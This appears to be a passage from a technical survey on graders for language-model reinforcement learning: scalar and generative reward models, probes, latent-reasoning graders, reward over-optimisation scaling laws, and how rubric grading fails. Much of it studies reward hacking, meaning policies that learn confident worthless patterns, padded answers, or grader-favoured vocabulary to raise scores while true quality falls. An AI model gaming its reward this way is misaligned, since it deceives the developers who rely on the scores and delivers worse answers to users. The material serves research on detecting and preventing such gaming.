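A probability of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" gives a reward of 2.20, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.41. The grader needs only one token of output, and changing the principle changes what it rewards. Wang and colleagues call this a scalar model, although its score comes from a language model's ordinary output. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter version that reasons in writing before answering.

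| Grader | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Yes or no, one token | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Yes or no after written reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| RewardAnything | 83.1 | 62.6 | 73.5 |

The one-token grader and the Bradley-Terry model were trained on the same prompts and responses. The grader scored higher on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and PrincipleBench. JudgeBench contains difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, and PrincipleBench tests qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition against human labels. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the grader scored 80.5 and the Bradley-Terry model 64.2, but the grader scored slightly lower on the easy pairs.

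Some of this advantage came from choosing a principle to suit each category of test question, and the Bradley-Terry model could not use these principles. When Wang and colleagues used "accuracy of information" for every question, the one-token grader's score fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench. It still scored higher than the Bradley-Terry model, but it lost most of its advantage on JudgeBench.

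The version with written reasoning did better on correctness but worse on PrincipleBench, where it scored below every scalar model tested. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason about maths and code give too much weight to correctness when the principle concerns something else. The two versions started from different base models, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference. The result suggests that scores on difficult reasoning questions are a poor basis for choosing a dialogue grader.

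Position bias is another explanation for RewardAnything's low JudgeBench score. The model reads the candidate responses together, and it chose correctly 77.1 per cent of the time when the better response came first but 65.1 per cent when it came second. JudgeBench gives credit only if the grader is right in both orders. A grader that scores each response separately, as a scalar model does, cannot have this bias.

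### Fine distinctions and stable scores

A scalar model can give almost any number, so two responses rarely tie, and it gives the same response the same score each time. Both properties suit GRPO. Generative graders produce more ties and noisier scores, though voting reduces both problems. Voting cannot help a scalar model because it makes the same errors each time it scores a response.

A finer-grained score is not necessarily more accurate. *RewardBench 2* tests this with questions such as "name a colour of the rainbow". Suppose a grader gives "red" a score of 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5. Both correct answers beat the wrong one, but the gap between them is four times the gap between "green" and "brown". A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer "red" to "green" more strongly than it learned to avoid mistakes. The benchmark therefore gives credit for scoring correct answers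 close together as well as for ranking them above wrong ones. The leading Skywork model scored 81.2 on this part and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.1, so neither kind of model had a clear advantage.

How finely graders score responses may explain why generative graders can lose their advantage over scalar ones when used for training. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative and a scalar grader from the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same preferences. The generative grader was clearly better at choosing between two responses, but that advantage largely disappeared when each grader supplied rewards for reinforcement learning.

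In that experiment, the generative grader compared each response with a reference response from the policy, and the reward was the probability that the new response was better. As in Constitutional AI, written reasoning usually pushes this probability close to 0 or 1. A slightly better response and a much better one can then both receive about 1, so GRPO learns little from the difference. The probability also measures the grader's confidence in its verdict, not how much better the response is.

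Wang and colleagues solve this by comparing the sampled responses with each other and counting wins. If the grader's choices are consistent, four responses score 3, 2, 1 and 0. The trained policy scored 41.3 per cent on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 with their ranking methods, compared with 35.8 per cent using probabilities. Win counts reflect the size of the differences in quality less fully than the researchers argue, because the winner scores 3 whether it is far better than the runner-up or barely better. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 calls, so they also developed a version that needs fewer calls because it compares each response with a few fixed ones.

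### Cost

The one-token grader in *RLBFF* took less than 0.1 seconds per task, and the generative graders took more than 10. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run, described earlier, needed more than five million scores. Computing five million scores one after another would take about six days at 0.1 seconds each and about 19 months at 10 seconds each. Developers score many responses in parallel, so in practice the slower graders mainly require more hardware. Training the grader takes less compute by comparison and is done only once. DeepSeek-GRM's training took about 35 hours on 128 A100 GPUs.

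Adding a scalar layer after a written critique saves little computation, because the model still has to write the critique. It also makes voting less useful. When Liu and colleagues averaged eight scores from their grader of this type, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM. The scalar layer gave nearly the same score even when the critiques differed.

### Verdicts from small models

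A small language model's internal activations may yield better judgments than its written verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares three ways of obtaining verdicts on rubric criteria from the same Qwen3 models. The first asks for a written verdict, and the second compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The third uses a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. Only the probe is trained.

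| Method | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | 0.443 | 0.609 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 0.449 | 0.756 |
| Probe | 0.835 | 0.864 |

The figures measure agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on science questions, using an F1 score that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The probes had an advantage because, unlike the other two methods, they were trained on GPT-4o's labels. Fine-tuning the 1.7-billion-parameter model on such labels raised the score of its written verdicts to 0.708, so training explains much, but not all, of the gap.

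The researchers then trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter policy with different graders. The policy's score on science rubrics rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the 1.7B probe and to 0.594 with written verdicts from the 8B model. Grading took 2.3 hours with the probe and 25.0 hours with written verdicts. The probe shortened the whole run only from 11.2 to 8.9 hours, because grading ran in parallel and the policy still had to write its responses. GPT-4o also scored the trained policies, which again favours the grader trained to imitate it.

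Labelling the probe's 500 training responses cost about $2.43, so developers could afford to train a new probe for each subject. They may need to, because a probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, while one trained on medical rubrics scored 0.782. A probe's output doesn't include reasons, but developers can still see which criteria it marked as met.

### Compressed reasoning

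Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, kept the reasoning but shortened it. An ordinary generative grader chooses one token at each step and reads it back before choosing the next. Their grader, LatentGRM, reads back a blend of several possible tokens. If $E[v]$ is the list of numbers that represents token $v$ inside the model, and $\alpha_{i,v}$ is the weight of that token at step $i$, the blend is

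$$z_i = \sum_v \alpha_{i,v}\,E[v]$$

Each blend can carry more information than a single word. The researchers trained the grader to compress about eight tokens of a written evaluation into each step. They placed the breaks between complete claims where possible, which worked better overall than breaking at fixed intervals.

With the same base model, training data and rubrics, LatentGRM scored slightly higher than a grader that writes its evaluations in full. Using 8 billion parameters and five votes per comparison, LatentGRM averaged 69.0 per cent on eight tests and the written grader averaged 68.1. Nearly all of that lead came from one test of whether responses stay on topic. LatentGRM was also faster. On 716 chat comparisons, it averaged 74 steps per evaluation and took 88 seconds in total on eight GPUs, while the written grader averaged 660 steps and took 540 seconds. Across four sets,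 LatentGRM was 6.1 to 7.0 times as fast.

The drawback is that nobody can read the blended steps directly. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn them back into text, and it recovered the verdicts on individual criteria almost perfectly. However, they measured this on steps compressed from existing written evaluations, where the right text was known. The recovered text may be less faithful to reasoning that LatentGRM produced by itself. Written reasoning has a similar weakness, since the critiques examined earlier often gave poor reasons for a correct verdict.

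### From benchmark scores to training

Developers mostly use benchmarks to choose a grader for training, but the scores predict performance better in some uses than in others. *RM-Bench* reports that graders with higher scores were better at picking the best of several answers in maths and coding. Malik and colleagues found a strong link between RewardBench 2 scores and picking the best answer, but also found that a high-scoring grader can train a poor policy if the two come from different model families. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

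The small probes show the same mismatch. The 8B probe was more accurate than the 1.7B probe but trained a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also finds that the most accurate grader on a benchmark's fixed responses need not be the best one to train against. A policy in training keeps producing new responses, including kinds that no benchmark contains.

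## Why maximising an imperfect grader can lower quality

A grading error that is rare on a benchmark can become common in training, because the policy moves towards whatever the grader scores highly. Researchers had often seen this before Gao and colleagues measured it systematically with scalar reward models.

### How true quality rises and falls

Tracking true quality through a training run would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

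They plotted the results against $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. If $R(d)$ is the change in the reference score, these formulas fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would be a gain of 1 at $d=2$, which takes about 148 samples. The gain would fall back to zero at $d=4$, but reaching that point would take about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

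Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. In the best-of-n example, halving $\beta$ would double both the distance to the peak and the gain. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The amount of training data also mattered, since proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

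Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality, so choosing higher scores still improves quality, but by half as much as the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

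The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of how much retraining the proxy on fresh responses would help. Splitting a run into $k$ stages, with a new proxy for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final quality. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same across stages, which the researchers did not test.

The study's design does not account for any difference between the reference grader's preferences and what people want. The study also warns that its formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a grader, which the models it tested could not do. The formulas give the size of the damage but do not predict which flaw the policy will exploit.

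### What later experiments add

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses the same design with a 70-billion-parameter reference grader and scalar proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It derives a limit on the improvement that $M$ comparisons can support when the policy's KL divergence is at most $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain KL divergence, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement. More data raises the limit slowly. With $p=1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by about 37 per cent.

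The measured peaks grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, while $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3 per cent. The experiment therefore supports slow growth much more firmly than it supports the exact formula.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which need no separate reward model, though a simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality.

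*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to language-model graders. The reference grader was gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict its scores from 0 to 9. When policies were trained against graders that scored responses without reasoning first, the training reward again kept rising while the reference score began to fall. With graders that reasoned first, the reference score stayed high, but the policies had learned to write responses that the reference grader also overrated. A high reference score is therefore weak evidence of quality if both graders overrate the same responses.

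### A grader that is right about almost everything

A small region of false positives can cause a collapse. Suppose a policy answers correctly 20 per cent of the time, and its grader accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. The grader then accepts 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 24 per cent of answers, and five in six of those are right.

Now suppose the grader accepts a worthless pattern 60 per cent of the time, such as a confident paragraph that claims to give a complete answer but doesn't. The policy hardly ever writes this pattern at first. After training, the pattern makes up 90 per cent of responses, and the other 10 per cent are like those the policy wrote before training.

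| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the grader | 24% | 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 24% ≈ 56% |
| Correct | 20% | 0.1 × 20% = 2% |

The reward has more than doubled, while correctness has fallen by nine tenths. The grader has not changed, but its false-positive rate has risen from 5 per cent to more than half because the policy now writes the wrong answers that the grader tends to accept. A test on the original policy's responses would have correctly put the rate at 5 per cent at the time.

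Training can favour the pattern even though a right answer scores 1 and the pattern averages 0.6, because the policy cannot always produce a right answer. On prompts it cannot solve, the alternatives are other wrong answers, which the grader accepts only 5 per cent of the time. Training makes the pattern common on those prompts, and since the same parameters handle all prompts, the policy can start using it on ones it could have solved. If the policy solved one prompt in five and used the pattern only on the others, the grader would accept 68 per cent of responses and correctness would stay at 20 per cent. That is more reward than the policy gets when correctness collapses to 2 per cent, but the reward still rises during the collapse.

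### Decline after a gain, or from the start

Some graders reward errors from the first step. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a grader that only passes or fails responses and makes random mistakes. The outcome depends on the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, a difference known as Youden's index, $J$. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then

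$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Wrong answers gradually disappear when $J$ is positive, with noise only slowing the process, but come to dominate when $J$ is negative. A grader that accepted 40 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, perhaps because it favoured a confident tone, would have a $J$ of −0.2 and make the policy worse immediately. Experiments on Python problems, with artificial mistakes added to the rewards, showed the predicted change in outcome at $J = 0$.

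In the acceptance example, $J$ starts at 0.95 and is still about 0.44 after the collapse. The theory does not predict the collapse because it gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance and assumes that the policy sometimes answers the prompt correctly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory on errors that arise naturally from incomplete code tests. As predicted for a positive $J$, wrongly accepted programs did not become more common overall. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to real bugs, and these were concentrated in particular tasks, so the overall rate can hide problems in individual tasks.

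Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example of how a proxy can help at first and then do harm. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that average true quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They compare the rise and fall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

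One demonstration used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a proxy that was correct except among its top-scoring responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. If the faulty region is the top 5 per cent, a single sample has a 5 per cent chance of landing in it. The chance that at least one sample does is 40 per cent with 10 samples and 92 per cent with 50. Picking the highest-scoring of $n$ samples therefore mostly benefits from the accurate part of the proxy when $n$ is small, but nearly always selects from the faulty part when $n$ is large.

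*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a numerical example of both kinds of decline. A model has five possible outputs. The most common is worthless and makes up half of its responses, while the best makes up 16 per cent. Proxy A gives its highest scores to two rare, poor outputs. Proxy B scores every output nearly correctly except the common worthless one, which it scores 0.9. The table shows the average results of best-of-n selection, calculated from Wahi's probabilities and scores.

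| Samples | Score from A | True quality using A | Score from B | True quality using B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

A developer who used proxy A and stopped at 8 samples would more than double the true quality, but proxy B has no good stopping point. People checking a short trial would notice the problem with B, but A would look excellent to them.

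### Why errors among the best responses matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Chasing the Tail* which grading errors do the most damage. Their theory makes three main assumptions. First, true quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over the starting policy's responses. Second, the proxy only rearranges the ranking, so responses of equal quality get equal scores and the scores are also uniform. Third, training reaches the exact optimum for a reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ (not the $\beta$ in Gao and colleagues' formulas).

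If $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response with proxy score $u$, the trained policy's average quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to responses with high proxy scores. At $\beta=0.1$, about 63 per cent of the trained policy's responses come from the tenth that had the highest proxy scores before training. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so graders with different errors can easily be compared at the same divergence. The table applies the formula to three graders. One is perfect, one reverses the order of the worst half of responses, and one reverses the order of the best half.

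| KL divergence | Perfect grader | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Grading errors on the worst half of responses hardly matter, because the trained policy stops writing those responses, but errors on the best half cause quality to rise and then fall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a grader can guide training well if it ranks the best responses correctly, even if it misjudges most of the others.

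That conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption, that equally bad responses always get equal scores. This assumption rules out cases like the acceptance example, where a worthless pattern scores far above other worthless responses. A real grader has to rank excellent responses correctly and also keep bad ones out of the top scores.

### Refining rubrics on excellent and varied responses

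Excellent responses are rare in a weak policy's output, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. It then compared two strong responses and revised the rubric to distinguish between them. For several rounds, the method scored a pool of responses with the current rubric and used the top two to revise it again.

One prompt described a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye. Two responses gave the right diagnosis and tied at 18 out of 20 under the original rubric. The revised rubric added, among other things, a criterion for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and the two responses then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

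The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini to check the criteria. For comparison, they trained scalar reward models on pairs labelled by GPT-4.1. The table gives the results for medical prompts. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Source of the reward | Win rate (%) | HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, trained on the starting policy's responses | 26.8 | 30.4 |
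| Scalar model, trained on a stronger model's responses | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| Scalar model, trained on both | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| Original rubrics | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Rubrics refined on one good pair | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| Rubrics refined on one excellent pair | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Rubrics refined on four excellent pairs | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Rubrics refined on four excellent, varied pairs | 34.4 | 35.1 |

The original rubrics did no better than the scalar models, so the advantage came from the refinement. Using varied responses from 16 leading models helped further. In longer runs, policies trained with the original rubrics, or with rubrics refined on one pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Policies trained with rubrics refined on four varied pairs also declined, but much later.

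The comparison with scalar models is uneven. The rubrics drew on GPT-4.1's knowledge and a capable grader, while the scalar models started from an 8-billion-parameter model and were trained on only 5,000 pairs from each source. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other developers have trained successful scalar models on up to 20 million examples. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, though the trend is the same on HealthBench.

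Accuracy on strong responses explains only part of the improvement. The original rubrics picked the better of two strong responses 40.3 per cent of the time, with ties counted as errors. Using four excellent pairs raised this to 49.2 per cent. Using four varied pairs raised it to only 47.9 per cent but produced the better policy. The varied pairs may have helped more because they covered more kinds of response, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

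### Training, selection and prompts compared

Developers can optimise against a grader by training the policy, selecting among its responses, or rewriting its prompt and keeping the versions that score best. Wahi compares these methods in a theoretical paper with no new experiments on language models.

Training can make a behaviour frequent even if the original model almost never showed it, and the resulting parameters are hard to inspect. Selection among $n$ responses can only return something the model has already written, so it is unlikely to return a rare exploit unless $n$ is large. A prompt is easy to read and undo, but even a one-line edit can change behaviour a great deal, and a flawed instruction affects every conversation that uses it.

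Staying close to the original model limits the damage in theory. If the grader's error, meaning proxy score minus true quality, always lies within a range of width $W$, optimisation can change the average error by at most

$$W\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$$

With $W=1$ and a KL divergence of 0.02, the change is at most 0.1. At a KL divergence of 2, the limit is 1, which excludes no possible change. The policy with the larger KL divergence is also not necessarily the worse one. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the grader overrates by a full point. A policy that moves away from that output has a KL divergence of 0.28 and an average error of 0.15, while one that moves slightly towards it has a KL divergence of only 0.013 but an average error of 0.40.

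The five-output example shows why none of the three methods (training, selection or prompting) is always safest. Wahi models training as freely redistributing probability among the outputs, and prompting as a limited shift in one direction. With proxy A, true quality under training reaches about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. Under selection, it peaks at 0.68 and then approaches 0.10. Under prompting, it ends at 0.60 because prompting cannot concentrate entirely on the rare bad output. With proxy B, the overrated output is already common, and quality under prompting falls to 0.04. Restricting the method therefore protects quality only when the restriction stops it from concentrating on outputs the grader overrates.

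Gao and colleagues compared two of these methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n, on real models. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n for the same improvement in quality, but it eventually reached a higher peak in quality.

Prompt optimisation has produced reward hacking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi describes an automated prompt change that raised the share of explanations a grader approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used vocabulary the grader favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

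The methods can also reinforce each other. A new prompt may make an exploit more common, selection may then favour it, and training on the selected responses will build it into the model's parameters. The KL divergence formula for best-of-n measures only the distance from the model with its new prompt, so it does not cover the whole process.

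## Errors by the grader and gaps in the rules

A policy can earn more reward from a rubric without improving, either because the grader credits criteria that the response does not meet or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. A more accurate grader would reduce grading errors, but it would not fill gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed an experiment that measures the two problems separately.

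### A weak grader and a strong one

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics written by language models. In each domain, they trained one policy against GPT-4o-mini and another against GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate grader that costs more to run. All other settings stayed the same.

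A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics but never supplied the reward. Before training, the researchers compared both graders with the panel's majority verdicts on the original model's responses. The table gives percentages of all verdicts.

| Training grader | Agreed with panel, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreed with panel, science | Wrongly credited, science |
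|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues tested each policy every 25 training steps on 300 held-out prompts. At each checkpoint they looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training grader now marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

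$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{c \in R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of newly credited criteria at checkpoint $t$ across all prompts, $R_t$ is the subset that the whole panel rejects, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. Suppose a policy has gained credit for three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 5. The exploitation rate is then 5/10, or 50 per cent. The measure is cautious, because the rate would be zero if one panel member had accepted that criterion.

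With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

These figures describe new credit, not the whole reward. Criteria that have just changed from unmet to met probably include many borderline cases. That would explain why the weak grader's rate in medicine started at 39 per cent, although only about a tenth of its earlier verdicts were wrongful credits. Part of the later rise could have the same cause, because verdicts that flip by chance make up more of the new credit once a policy has little left to learn.

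The reward curves are clearer evidence of over-optimisation. In the weak medical run, the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar course:

| Training step | Weak grader (%) | Strong grader (%) |
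|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (19 per cent based on the paper's listed scores, although its text gives the loss as a quarter). The other policy peaked at step 350 and barely declined.

Using a larger policy did not prevent the problem. The researchers repeated the weak medical run with the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The panel gave these policies higher rewards, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

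### How far to trust the panel

The panel consists of language models, so its verdicts can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues checked them against about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from experts in each domain. The panel members had F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, level with the panel, so there is little reason to assume the panel is right when the two disagree. Some of the 15 to 28 per cent of new credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. The contrast between the weak and strong graders is better supported, because the experts' labels and HealthBench both favour the strong one. But the experts labelled responses from older GPT-4 models, so their labels do not test the panel on the kind of text a policy writes after long training. Each training run happened only once, so chance may account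 for some of the differences.

Calling three frontier models for every criterion is expensive, so the researchers also devised the self-internalisation gap, a warning sign calculated from the policy's own probabilities.

### Three recurring errors

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations, then wrote a sentence on why the training grader was wrong. The researchers sorted these sentences into three kinds of error. The table illustrates each kind with invented criteria for the customer with the late refund and the damaged parcel.

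| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "States the refund deadline and explains what to do if it has passed" | "Refunds arrive within 14 days." |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | "States that returning the parcel is free" | "We will email you a return label." |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | "States that card refunds take up to ten working days" | "Refund times depend on your bank." |

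In nearly all the compound cases, the reply met one condition and missed another. In almost half of the cases of implied content, the reply made the main claim but left out a required reason or qualification. The third group also includes replies that replaced the required concept with a related one.

The most common error occurred even though the grading prompt told the graders to accept a criterion only if the response met every part of it. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds of error each made up nearly the same share of the total for both graders, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general limitations of rubric grading rather than blind spots of one model.

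Their method may have made the graders look more alike than they are. GPT-5.4 was told to describe only the logical structure of each error and leave out the subject matter, so a weakness specific to drug doses, for example, would not have shown up. The categories also describe errors without identifying the biases behind them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that several biases are usually entangled in a real training run, and instead deliberately put known biases into a grader.

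### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Even a perfect grader cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) studies this problem in rubrics for legal work. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 prompts to compare the original model with the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The three panel models judged the responses once with the rubric and once without it. Without the rubric, they rated five qualities and overall quality from 1 to 7.

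The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. The table shows the ratings given without the rubric and the changes when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
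| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

A better training grader reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one, according to GPT-5.4 alone. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31. The science run with the strong grader came closest to matching its original model, but it still won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons made without a rubric.

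The judges' instructions contributed to this result. The judges were told to score a response that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so a longer answer could lose points even if each claim was just as reliable. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but another researcher might have given more credit for completeness.

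### Why rubrics favour long, crowded answers

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics focused too much on what to include and too little on what to avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. The split in HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1 and 22.5 per cent, which fits the smaller drop in quality there.

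Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria of equal weight, all of which reward content. An extra paragraph with a 10 per cent chance of meeting one more criterion raises the expected reward by 0.005, and no criterion penalises the paragraph for being irrelevant or false. GRPO will therefore tend to favour the longer answer. The extra claims also make errors more likely. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60 per cent of the time, and an answer with 40 claims only 13 per cent of the time.

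The trained policy behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It met 42.5 per cent of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6, but its score on the criteria about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6 to 49.6. The largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was on safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer. The score on criteria that require a specific factual statement, which make up half of the weight, rose only from 21.1 to 33.7 per cent.

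The researchers also followed the same prompts through training. When a response met more presence criteria, it tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect did not change (−0.01), so responses seem to have gained errors mostly because they made more claims.

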